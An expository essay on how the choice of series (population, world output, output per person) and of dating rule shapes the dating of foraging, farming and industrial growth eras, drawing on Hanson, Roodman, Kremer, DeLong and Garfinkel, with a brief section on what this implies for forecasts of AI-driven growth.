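# Which quantity to use for dating eras of economic growth: population, output, output per person, energy or information processing

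## Growth modes, doubling times and the need to choose a series

Economists and historians often divide the human past into three periods, in which people lived mainly by hunting and gathering, then by farming, then by industry. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson dates foraging from a few million years ago, farming from about ten thousand years ago and industry from a few hundred years ago. He puts the doubling time at roughly a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and fifteen years under industry. Each period is a growth mode, meaning a long period in which one way of growing dominates and some chosen quantity doubles at a roughly steady pace. An era boundary is the date at which one growth mode is said to give way to the next.

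A doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double. When growth is slow, it is about 70 divided by the yearly percentage growth rate, so 2% a year means about 35 years and 0.1% a year means about 700. This rule is less accurate when growth is fast. At 30% a year it gives 2.3 years, but the actual doubling time is 2.6.

A growth mode is defined in terms of "some chosen quantity", so dating one requires choosing what to measure. Most formal models of the very long run have used population, because estimates of it go back many thousands of years and because, as Hanson (1998) notes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, people regard it as relatively objective. Hanson used total world output instead because wealth has grown faster than population over the last century or so. Others favor different quantities, and the growth rates of these quantities do not all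 change at the same dates.

### Population, income and their product

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It is tied to two of its rivals by an identity:

GWP = population × output per person

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts its series for gross world product (GWP) by multiplying population by output per person. In 10,000 BCE about 4 million people lived on about $400 each a year, in 1990 dollars, which gives a GWP of $1.6 billion. The $400 is a conventional figure for bare subsistence that nobody measured, so GWP for the remote past is largely a population estimate multiplied by an assumption. Its agreement with the population series therefore doesn't independently confirm either one.

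GWP is population times income per person, so when growth is slow, its growth rate is very nearly the sum of their growth rates. Roodman's starting point is 4 million people with an income of $400 each. If population then grows by 0.1% a year and income per person stays constant, population and GWP both double in about 700 years, to 8 million people and $3.2 billion, while the income series shows no growth. If population instead stays constant and income per person grows by 2% a year, GWP doubles in 35 years while the population series shows no growth.

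### Malthusian conditions

The case with growing numbers and flat incomes is close to the standard account of the world before industry. Economists call the circumstances that produce it Malthusian conditions, after Thomas Malthus: better technology leads to more people and leaves income per person about where it was. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, give the mechanism in a compact model. Workers farm a fixed amount of land, X, with technology of level A. If there are L workers, each produces

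output per worker = (A × X / L)^α

where α lies between 0 and 1. More workers on the same land means less for each. Parents spend a fixed share of their income on children, so the number of surviving children per adult rises in proportion to income. At one particular income each adult raises exactly one surviving child (the model gives every child a single parent) and population stands still.

Suppose that α is one half and that better ploughs and seeds double A. Output per worker rises by 41%. Each adult now raises 1.41 children, so the next generation is 41% larger. It works the same land, so its income is only 19% above the old level. The generation after that is 68% larger than the original, and its income is 9% above the old level. The process ends when population has doubled and income has returned to its old level. In the model, long-run population is proportional to A. Long-run income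 equals the cost of raising a child divided by the share of income that parents spend on children, so it does not depend on technology.

Steady progress, unlike a single improvement, holds income slightly above that floor. Population growth of 0.1% a year amounts to about 2.5% per generation of 25 years, and in the model, sustaining that growth requires an income 2.5% above the floor. If technical progress sped up tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1% a year, the population series would show a new growth mode, but income would rise only once, by little more than 2%, which no one could detect in ancient data.

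The result holds only if higher living standards raise population growth and extra labour brings diminishing returns because land is fixed. Ashraf and Galor tested the prediction across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. They used the time since a region took up farming as a proxy for its technology. To guard against reverse causation, they also used the number of plant and animal species that its early inhabitants could have domesticated. Better land and technology went with denser populations. The estimated effects on income per person were about a tenth as large as those on population density and were not distinguishable from zero.

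English evidence suggests that population adjusted slowly to income. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and that half of a population loss from plague remained more than a century later. Wages could therefore stay well above the floor for several hundred years, so "income per person did not grow" is a fair summary over millennia but a poor one over a century or two. Population can also rise long after the technical advance that caused it. This delay hardly matters for dating the start of farming, which scholars place to the nearest millennium at best, but it matters a good deal for dating industry.

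### Three rules for dating a boundary

Even after choosing a series, dating eras requires a rule for what counts as a boundary. Researchers use at least three such rules, often without stating which.

Hanson fits the series as a combination of components, each growing at its own steady rate, and dates a new mode from when its component becomes larger than the older one. This dominance date falls long after the new activity begins. A sector that starts as 1% of an economy and grows at 5% a year needs about 96 years to become the larger part if the rest of the economy grows at 0.1%. The date also depends heavily on how the components combine. Using the same series of world product, Hanson dates industry's dominance to 1903 if the components simply add up, and to 2020 if old and new modes can complement each other, though the two versions fit the data almost equally well.

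A trend break is a date at which a statistical model lets the long-run growth rate of a series change. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fit straight segments to the logarithm of annual output estimates for 1270 to 1913, covering England before 1700 and Britain after it. Leaving aside the jumps around the Black Death, output per person has breaks at 1663, 1707 and 1822, with growth of 0.03% a year before 1663 and 1.03% after 1822. Total output has breaks at 1476 and 1781, and grows by 2.04% a year after 1781. The method and underlying estimates are the same for both series, but the break nearest to the industrial revolution comes 41 years earlier in total output, which also reflects population growth, than in output per person.

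Those dates depend partly on the analyst's choices. Crafts and Mills chose them by eye, starting from a narrative history, because the available algorithms did not suit their model. They also report that another team, which allowed only two breaks and continued the per-person series to 2011, had placed the breaks at 1582 and 1853. The two teams' dates for the last break in output per person differ by 31 years, which is not much less than the shift from changing the series.

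The remaining rule dates an era from the year in which growth first passes a fixed threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that in the data behind Roodman's work GWP growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. The rule is simple and needs no fitted model, but it tends to give earlier dates for GWP than for population or income per person. GWP's growth rate is the sum of theirs, so while both are growing, GWP passes any threshold no later than either of them. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900. Its long-run trend has never reached 3%, so applying that threshold to income per person would imply that the industrial era has not yet begun.

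A fair comparison of series must apply the same dating rule to each. Otherwise, differences that come from the rule will be attributed to the series. For example, Bouscasse and colleagues find that English productivity growth began in 1600, some sixty years before Crafts and Mills's first lasting acceleration in output per person. But Bouscasse and colleagues infer productivity from wages and population, by estimating how much employers would pay for a given supply of labour, whereas Crafts and Mills look for kinks in an output series. The sixty-year gap could come from the quantity measured, the data or the method, so the two dates alone don't establish that productivity moved first.

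### Growth without boundaries

All of this assumes that there are boundaries to find. Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), puts the alternative in one line:

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is the size of the economy or the population and s is a constant. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic in the broad sense: the rate rises with the size of the quantity. (Some writers keep the word for the case where B equals 1.) Roodman's estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55. Each doubling then takes about 68% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a little over three times the length of the first. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No real economy can do that, so the equation must fail somewhere along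 the way, but it may still describe the past.

On a hyperbolic curve, farming and industry are parts of a single acceleration rather than separate modes, and there need not be a sharp boundary between them. The dating rules will still produce one, because the growth rate passes 0.3% and 3% on definite dates, and straight segments fitted to a steepening curve must meet at kinks.

Roodman tested whether the familiar revolutions are more than noise around the curve. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and ran it forward many times with random shocks. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated outcomes. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even when the model was fitted to all the earlier data. Three consecutive results this high suggest that the nineteenth century broke with what came before. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model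 predicts.

The data for earlier periods are too weak to support firm conclusions. Garfinkel found little support for a long hyperbolic trend and judged a one-off transition around the industrial revolution at least as consistent with the evidence. He also traced one widely used set of population figures, for 10,000 to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. His regression on population up to 1700 gave a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with either plain exponential growth or a fair amount of acceleration. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that three separate exponentials need more parameters and fit the period after 1500 badly. He accepted that farming is the one transition where theory would predict a jump, at the point where people grow more food than they find. The industrial transition has better data than farming, but too many competing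 explanations.

### The candidates, and what hangs on them for AI

Researchers use five main series to date eras of economic growth. Population is the number of people alive. Gross world product is the value of everything they produce in a year. Output per person is the output of the world or of one country divided by its population. Energy capture is the energy people obtain as food, fuel and raw materials, either per person or in total. Information-processing capacity is how much information machines, or machines and brains together, can store, send or compute. Researchers also use hybrids, such as the economist Bradford DeLong's technology index, which combines population with income per person.

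The choice of series matters beyond specialists because people use these series to form expectations about artificial intelligence. Davidson finds that extrapolating output per person in the leading economies keeps growth near 2% a year until 2100, while extrapolating ten thousand years of GWP pushes growth past 30% a year, Davidson's definition of "explosive", within a few decades. Davidson would rely more on output per person for the near future, since its data are newer and better, and give GWP more weight over longer horizons.

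The quantity behind past acceleration matters more here than whether growth came in distinct modes or followed a smooth curve. Holden Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth* that a history of distinct modes also raises the question of whether a faster one could follow, but thinks the case for a growth explosion is somewhat weaker on that reading. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether growth sped up because the economy was larger or because there were more people. If people were the cause, falling birth rates point to a lasting slowdown, unless machines can replace human workers.

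In that event the series would diverge more than they ever have. The researcher Damon Binder estimates in Forethought's July 2026 interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, that an economy would double about once a year if it could reproduce its own equipment and labour cost nothing. The human population cannot grow nearly that fast. AI Impacts notes that doubling it in much less than ten to twenty years would take radical changes in fertility.

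## World population

Population was long the standard series for dating eras, partly because it is a simple count. One person in 8000 BCE counts the same as one person now, so nobody has to find ancient prices or correct for inflation. Estimates also go back a million years, further than any independent estimate of income. In Ashraf and Galor's model, long-run population under Malthusian conditions is proportional to technology, so historians can use population to gauge technology when they have no record of ploughs or seeds. Economists built a theory of growth on that property, which held for most of history but failed in the twentieth century.

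### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They argued that crowding slows the growth of species whose members compete for food, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, but that people communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster than a small one. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes this hypothesis as the equation already given for hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate is proportional to N^B, where N is the number of people. If B is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A population that needs 33 years for its next doubling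 will need about 17 for the following one, then 8, then 4, and so on. These doubling times add up to 66 years, after which the population would be infinite.

The three authors fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about 1.01. The curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average, which is close for figures spanning two thousand years. At any date on it, the next doubling takes roughly half the time left until late 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, spells out what that meant: a doubling about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

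The exact day of von Foerster's predicted doomsday, 13 November 2026, was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that it was von Foerster's birthday and the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

For 1 July 2026 the equation gives about 475 billion people, growing at that moment at about 265% a year. The United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) are 8.30 billion people and growth of 0.83%. Even with doomsday moved to 2032, the late end of its margin of error, and the other constants unchanged, the equation gives 31 billion people for 2026.

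The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's projections were relatively accurate through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993, thirty years after the population growth rate peaked. In 1963 the world's population was growing by over 2% a year, while the equation gives about 1.6% for that year. Population therefore exceeded the projections for a while, and this surplus hid the later shortfall in growth. Someone tracking the number of people instead of its growth rate would have dated the change three decades late.

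Cohen explains the failure by saying that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, which has no term for such a choice, but less fair to the paper, which called for some control on births to bring the average family down to just above two children.

### Deevey's series and Kremer's model

In the same autumn Edward Deevey published a coarse population series in *Scientific American* that went back to 1 million BCE. He plotted it on logarithmic scales, counting time backwards from the present, so the span from 10 to 100 years ago is as wide as the span from 1,000 to 10,000. Roodman describes the chart as showing population climbing in waves, one each for toolmaking, farming and industry, that roughly follow a straight line. A straight line on those axes means that population approaches infinity around the present. The dispute over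 whether history consists of separate growth modes or one long acceleration was therefore already visible in 1960, since Deevey's chart has a wave for each revolution while von Foerster's group drew a single curve through the last two millennia.

The economist Michael Kremer gave the single curve an economic explanation in 1993. According to Newberry's *How has global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Kremer took several population figures for the time before 10,000 BCE from Deevey, most of the later ones from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and those from 1920 onwards from the United Nations.

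His model combines two assumptions. The first, which is Malthusian, is that income per person stays at its floor, so population grows as fast as technology. The second is that ideas come from people and everyone can use them. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and technology improves twice as fast. Population's growth rate is therefore also proportional to its size, which is the doomsday equation with B equal to 1. Roodman traces the parts of the model to earlier work, including a 1960 remark by Simon Kuznets that a larger population contains more geniuses and a 1988 model by Ronald Lee.

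Kremer tested the model by measuring how well the population at each date explained the yearly growth rate up to the next date. For the series up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 1.0 to 1.4, with the theoretical value of 1 at its lower edge. If B is 1.22, each doubling of the population takes 43% as long as the one before.

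Roodman regards Kremer's work as the only earlier work to apply proper econometrics to such a model, but he objects to how it handles chance. Kremer's method adds a separate random error to each interval. But if growth depends on size, an epidemic in one decade also lowers growth in later decades, and these effects build up over centuries. Ignoring this tends to understate how far history could have strayed from the curve. Roodman's own model, which he fitted to both population and output, carries the effects of each shock into later periods.

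Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that a positive B in the regression does not distinguish Kremer's theory from its rivals. Growth is much faster now than it was in the Stone Age, so any sample that includes the last few centuries will yield a positive B, even if growth jumped only once, around the industrial revolution. Kremer's theory differs in requiring growth to rise throughout the earlier period too. Roodman replied that Kremer had also checked whether the errors behaved like independent noise, which they generally will not if the curve has the wrong shape. That is a fair defence of the statistics, but it can't make up for poor data in the period where the theories disagree.

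### Where population puts the boundaries

Newberry compared six sets of world population estimates and preferred HYDE 3.2, a database of historical population and land use, for the period since 5000 BCE. Population was about level before 10,000 BCE, rose slowly until around 1700 and then rose steeply. Growth rates were typically about zero for foragers and 0.1% a year for farmers (doubling about every 700 years), and have typically been about 1% a year since the industrial revolution (doubling about every 70 years).

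The boundary at farming is less certain than it looks. HYDE begins in 10,000 BCE, so it cannot show that growth was slower before then. Kremer's series switches from Deevey's figures to those of McEvedy and Jones at about the same date, so a change in the growth rate there could come from the change of source.

Population also cannot have grown at a steady 0.1% a year throughout the farming era. At that rate, four million people in 10,000 BCE would have become about 500 billion by 1750. The actual population in 1750 was about 700 million, which implies average growth of only 0.04% a year and a doubling time of about 1,600 years. Either growth sped up within the farming era, as Kremer's theory requires, or spells of growth alternated with long setbacks. In both cases, population doubled at the steady pace that defines a growth mode only when averaged over thousands of years.

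The second boundary, at 1700 or 1750, is based on better data, but it may not mark the start of industry. Garfinkel points out that coal hardly mattered to growth before the nineteenth century. He also notes that historians think potatoes and maize, brought from the Americas after 1492, were a major cause of the population surge that followed. If so, part of the rise came from a single transfer of crops between continents. The transfer could count as technical progress, since better ships made it possible, but it is not what most people mean by the industrial revolution.

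Population growth also has a turning point in the middle of the industrial era. Ortiz-Ospina (2026) reports in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* that growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and had fallen below 1% by 2020. At the 2026 rate of 0.83%, the population would take 84 years to double, compared with less than 35 at the peak rate. It will probably never reach that doubling, since the United Nations (2024) expected it to reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly by 2100.

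If eras were dated by population alone, the industrial mode would appear to be ending. It was already over by 2020 if the threshold is growth of 1% a year, and it never began if the threshold is the 3% that Davidson applied to world output, because world population growth has never gone much above 2%. Yet economic growth continued, with gross world product doubling between 2000 and 2019 by Roodman's figures.

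Better technology no longer led to faster population growth. Worldwide, women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Lee's model simply assumes that technical advance slows population growth. Roodman cites a fuller account by the economist Oded Galor, in which new methods of production make education more valuable, and parents respond by having fewer children and spending more on each. Better technology then leads to fewer births, the reverse of the Malthusian rule.

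The slowdown can be read in two ways. If population only reflected the level of technology, it stopped doing so in the twentieth century and its recent figures can be ignored. If people drove technology by having ideas, slower population growth should eventually slow technology too. Alexander (2019) takes the second view in *1960*, arguing that the fall in population growth ended the acceleration toward infinite growth, and that AI could restart it by letting money buy researchers. On that view, population is still worth tracking even though it no longer moves with output, but a count that leaves out machines would not show the restart.

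### How thin the early figures are

All of this relies on ancient population estimates that are unreliable. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE, which cover most of the farming era, to one speculative paragraph. For the period before that, Newberry found that McEvedy and Jones had based their estimate partly on the population density of modern gorillas. They were candid about their methods, and joked that they had "pulled figures out of the sky" on rare occasions.

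Comparing several data sets offers little protection against error, because many of their figures come from the same sources. Newberry shows that Kremer, HYDE and the economic historian Angus Maddison all used figures from McEvedy and Jones, who relied on estimates made decades earlier. Von Foerster's group had tried to avoid this problem by discarding any estimate they suspected of being a copy. The demographer John Durand graded the estimates in another series, by Colin Clark, from A to D. Most received a D, which meant that Clark had no data for that place and time and had assumed a growth rate. Among the estimates for years before 1750, only those for China scored above a C.

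Jean-Noël Biraben compiled another series by collecting published figures for each country, drawing a curve through them based on what he knew of that country's history, and extending the curve into the past. If the compiler of such a series thought that farming set off a population boom, the series will contain one. An economist who later measures its growth rate is therefore partly measuring the compiler's beliefs about growth, and this is a worse problem for dating eras than ordinary inaccuracy would be.

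Instead of guessing past populations, researchers can count radiocarbon-dated archaeological remains from each century in a region and use the count as a rough index of its population, since more people leave more hearths, bones and tools. The main weaknesses, according to Newberry, are that old deposits decay, which makes early periods look emptier than they were, and that the amount people leave behind depends on how they live as well as on how many they are. The record can support estimates for particular regions and times, but it is too patchy for a world total.

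Garfinkel gathered several of these regional studies. They often show an isolated burst of rapid growth somewhere between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which the researchers usually attribute to the arrival of intensive farming. This would fit a separate farming mode that began at different dates in different places. Roodman called this his favourite part of the review. Garfinkel was unsure, though, whether the researchers had identified intensive farming independently of the boom or had given the name to whatever came just before it. He thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are nearly useless for choosing between the theories.

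Jabran Zahid and co-authors (2016) compared radiocarbon records and found that foraging populations had grown at about the same long-run rate as societies taking up farming, around 0.04% a year. If that is right, farming raised the number of people a region could support without speeding up long-run growth, and the clearest boundary in the population series largely disappears.

Other evidence supports the boundary. Newberry cites archaeological signs that birth rates rose sharply after the adoption of farming, and a genetic study that found population growth five times as fast as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. Neither is decisive, because more births need not mean more people if more children also died, and Newberry considers the genetic methods too crude for questions on this scale. Growth could also have been faster for some centuries without changing the average over several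 millennia, so the disagreement may be partly due to the methods averaging over different lengths of time.

### The replies to Garfinkel

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are very noisy, and that a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for 1 CE could account for the apparent speed-up after that date. He denied that this favours Garfinkel's alternative, because removing bad data leaves people with whatever they believed beforehand, and he thought a single, noisy acceleration was the simpler starting point.

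He also distrusted the radiocarbon evidence, because counts of remains are least reliable when a population is changing how it lives and what it makes, as happens at the farming boundary, when foragers become farmers. He was unconvinced by the bursts too. He had fitted curves to simulated histories in which growth accelerated smoothly apart from random shocks, and individual runs looked much like the regional records. Two exponentials joined at a convenient date also fit those runs well, even though the simulations contained no break.

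Christiano then tried to show that growth must have sped up at some point before industry. If population rose fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same growth rate from 10,000 BCE would have multiplied it about 13,000 times by 1 CE, from 4 million people to 52 billion, which is too large a gap to blame on errors in the estimates. He conceded that the argument is fragile. If population only doubled between 1 and 1500 CE, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold rise before 1 CE, to 400 million people, which is far less absurd. Garfinkel replied that one fast millennium may be chance, so the proper test is a regression over the whole period.

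Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer's theory has it, when what matters is whether B is above zero. Garfinkel agreed. When asked, in effect, what would count as confirmation, he said he would want accurate data for 5000 BCE to 1700 CE to give an estimate of B that was not significantly below 0.5. The upper end of the range from his own regression up to 1700 was roughly 0.5, so the result is borderline even by his standard.

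They also disagreed about whether population size could plausibly drive growth at all. Garfinkel objected that, under a simple version of the theory, the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BCE would soon innovate faster than the modern world does if they had a larger planet and today's population. He thought institutions, culture and sources of energy were too important to treat as noise. Roodman responded that economists' "technology" already includes institutions and culture, since it covers everything that affects how much a society gets from its resources, and that more people may mean more societies trying different arrangements. This saves the theory but makes "technology" so broad that it is hard to observe except through population itself.

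Neither side showed that population figures from before 1500 can distinguish one long acceleration from a few separate growth modes. The case for starting a new era at farming rests more on the argument that growing food differs from finding it than on the population figures.

### The Black Death

The plague that reached England in 1348 shows a problem with using population to measure productive ability. Population fell by nearly half, but the survivors had the same land and still knew how to plough, build mills and keep accounts. A population series shows as large a collapse as if half of all useful knowledge had been lost.

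Ashraf and Galor's equation gives a rough size for the error. With α at one half, halving the number of workers raises output per worker by 41% and lowers total output by 29%, with no change in technology. Kremer's simplified model cannot represent this, because it holds income at its floor and so ties population to technology at every moment. With B equal to 1, it also implies that population growth after the plague should run at half its earlier rate, whereas Malthusian reasoning implies faster growth as the population recovers.

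Population did grow in response, but slowly. A 41% rise in income is half a doubling in proportional terms, so the estimate by Bouscasse and colleagues implies that it would add only 1.5 to 3 percentage points to population growth per decade. At that pace, and with the effect fading as incomes fall back, closing half the gap takes 160 to 320 years. Throughout that time, population understates what people knew how to do.

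The recovery is also misleading, because a statistical test for trend breaks could easily classify it as a new growth mode. If a country loses half its people and regains them over 250 years, its population grows by 0.28% a year during the recovery, nearly three times the rate Newberry gives as typical for farmers, even without any new techniques. England may be an example. Crafts and Mills date one break in total output to 1476 but find none in output per person until 1663, so the earlier break must come mainly from population, which was still far below its level before the plague.

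## Gross world product

Gross world product (GWP) seems a natural replacement for population, because it measures what people produce and not just how many people there are. Roodman credits Hanson as the first to study output instead of population over a million years or so. Hanson's figures came mainly from DeLong, so his dates are no more reliable than those figures.

### The case for output

Hanson wants a series that tracks people's overall abilities, including the land they have settled, the capital they have built up and the techniques they use. He argues that population did this fairly well as long as Malthusian conditions held, but has missed much of the change since wealth began to grow faster than population a century or two ago. World product values goods and services at market prices, so it reflects how much population, technology and capital together help people get what they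 value. Hanson suggests that world product may be the better proxy for recent abilities.

The premise about wealth is well supported. In DeLong's figures, world population rose 3.9-fold between 1900 and 2000, while output rose about 19-fold. The premise about earlier times holds over millennia but not over a century or two, as the slow recovery from the plague showed. Inferring abilities from market prices is harder to defend, because it requires comparing the value of goods across centuries in which most of the goods changed.

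The argument also gives no reason to prefer output for the period before 1800. Hanson needs output and population to move together in those years, and they do so in DeLong's data only because DeLong calculated output from population.

### How DeLong turned head counts into output

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, DeLong (1998) multiplied Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person. For 1820 onwards he used Angus Maddison's income figures, which value each country's output in 1990 international dollars, a unit that corrects for price differences between countries. Maddison's figures began in 1820, so DeLong estimated earlier incomes from population growth.

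He had noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when world income was higher. Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. DeLong assumed that the same relation held in earlier times. His tables imply an income of about $340 when population stands still, so his rule amounts to

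income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % a year

Around the year 1, population was growing at about 0.056% a year, for which the rule gives an income of about $405. Population grew so slowly before 1500 that the rule always gives an income between $330 and $530 for that period.

DeLong defends these low, nearly flat income estimates in a longer version of the paper, which he reprinted at Equitable Growth in 2014. European settlers in the Americas, with plenty of land and food, doubled their numbers about once a generation, growing roughly 2.5% a year. World population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. He concludes that people must have had barely enough to keep their numbers from falling. He acknowledges that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air" by such inferences.

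Skeletal evidence supports DeLong's view that farmers were poor, but not the rise in income in his series. He infers higher income from faster population growth, so his series has income rising by more than a third between 10,000 and 1000 BCE. But men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches both today and among the foragers who lived just before farming, which suggests that people ate worse after they took up farming. Height also depends on disease, so it is not a direct measure of income. If income did fall, though, the farming boundary should be weaker in output than in population, and in DeLong's series it is slightly stronger.

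Maddison preferred simpler assumptions for the period before 1820, with no growth in income per person in Asia and Africa after 1500 and 0.2% a year in western Europe. DeLong published a variant of his own series with similar assumptions, keeping income per person flat before 1500. Maddison then extended his estimates back to the year 1 in *The World Economy* (2001). One reviewer regards the appendix containing these early figures as the book's main contribution. Maddison's early world totals cover only the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913, so there is none between 1700 and 1820, when most historians would look for the start of industry.

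Newberry found no other long-run estimates of world output close to best practice. These two are not independent, since both rely on McEvedy and Jones for early population figures.

In DeLong's series, population rises 225-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1800 CE, while income per person rises only 2.1-fold. He calculated even that small rise from population growth, so the series contains no separate evidence about output before 1820. Hanson's farming boundary, near 4700 BCE, comes from Kremer's population estimates, which rise from 4 million to only 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, then double from 7 to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BCE. Garfinkel traced these and other figures to a single speculative paragraph. DeLong notes that one author's estimate of the population around 5000 BCE is some eight times higher than everyone else's. If that estimate of about 40 million people is right,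 most of the farming boom came before Hanson's date.

After 1800, the output series adds information beyond population. From then until 2000, population rose sevenfold and income per person rose more than eightfold, an estimate based mostly on Maddison's evidence about production.

### Roodman's objections

Roodman rejected DeLong's income estimates when he built his own series. The relation between income and population growth comes from a century in which the world was leaving Malthusian conditions, and he sees little reason to apply it to the millennia when those conditions held. He also found the calculation uneven because DeLong paired income in 1800 with population growth over the next fifty years, but income in 1960 with growth over the next five. Some of the incomes in the regression were interpolations. DeLong also averaged each early growth rate with its neighbours without allowing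 for the lengths of the periods, so the 13 years after 1 CE count as much as the two centuries before.

DeLong's method did poorly when checked against Maddison's later estimates. Maddison has income per person falling from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rising to $566 by 1500. DeLong's method gives a large rise over the first thousand years, from $404 to $494, and then a small one, to $512 by 1500.

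Roodman is probably right about the method, but the choice makes little difference to the date of farming. The two estimates for the year 1000 differ by about 9%, whereas the compilers of HYDE put the uncertainty in world population in the year 1 at 75% in either direction. However, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population between Maddison's benchmark years, so in his series income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, from $551 to $541, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe. DeLong's series has the expected rise, from $331 to $476, but only because his average for 1400 includes the growth of population over the next two centuries.

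### The adjustment for new and better goods

Maddison valued the goods of the past at recent prices, which ignores the things that people in the past could not buy at any price. DeLong writes that he would be extremely unhappy to keep his present income if he could spend it only on things made before 1800. Under Maddison's method, that restriction would not count as a loss.

To correct for this, DeLong estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. If only a quarter of today's goods existed then, the range of goods has quadrupled. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of goods available, so DeLong multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by four. He called this step somewhat arbitrary and also published the series without it, labelled "ex-Nordhaus" after the economist William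 Nordhaus, who had argued that standard measures greatly understate growth.

The adjustment affects when the industrial era appears to begin because DeLong applied it only from 1800. He spread the factor of four evenly over two centuries, which adds about 0.7% a year to growth after 1800 and nothing before. Output growth rises from 0.6% a year in 1750–1800 to 1.4% in 1800–1850 in the adjusted series, but only to about 0.75% in the unadjusted series. If the industrial era begins when growth passes 1% a year, it begins after 1800 with the adjustment and after 1850 without it.

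Roodman left out DeLong's adjustment for better and more varied goods, which starts in 1800. He argues that goods also improved in quality and variety between 800 and 1800, by an unknown amount. If that earlier improvement was large, part of the jump in DeLong's series at 1800 results only from starting the adjustment then.

Hanson used the adjusted series, which worried the programmer Hal Finney, who read a draft of the paper. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Finney (2000) called product quality "awfully subjective" and wondered how meaningful it was to estimate world product over millennia at all. The draft had compared the results with those from the unadjusted series, but Hanson's text of May 2000 does not include the comparison.

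### Hanson's two fits

Hanson's series has 54 estimates of world product, each expressed as the number of people that output could support at subsistence. He replaced DeLong's figures for the time before 10,000 BCE with about ten thousand people in 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman doubts that these figures are better. The first comes from genetic evidence about how many people left descendants, and more may have been alive. The second appears to be an arithmetic error, since the area and population density in its source multiply to 9.65 million.

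These doubts affect the speed of the hunting mode but hardly affect later ones. The draft that Finney quotes used a series starting in 1 million BCE, and in one of its fits the hunting mode doubled every 130,000 years, compared with 224,000 in the May text. The doubling times for farming and industry were almost identical in the two versions.

Hanson's simpler model adds up several components, each growing at its own steady rate. He needed four because three fitted visibly worse. He identified three as hunting, farming and industry. The fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning, and he thought it only made the change from farming to industry slower than the sum of those two components would allow.

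His other model does without this extra component. It uses a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists use to describe how easily one thing can replace another:

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old component and y the new one. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. If a is very large, combined output is nearly equal to the larger component, so the economy switches abruptly from one mode to the other. As a approaches 0, the switch becomes more gradual.

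The growth rate of the total is an average of the two components' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, where x and y are the components' sizes. Suppose the new component is a tenth as large as the old. If a is 1, the components simply add, and the new one's growth rate has a weight of 9%. If a is 2.4, Hanson's best fit for the change from hunting to farming, the weight is only 0.4%, and the new component has almost no effect yet. If a is 0.094, his best fit for the change from farming to industry, the weight is already 45%. He suggests that farming mostly replaced hunting because they competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and farms adopted industrial techniques.

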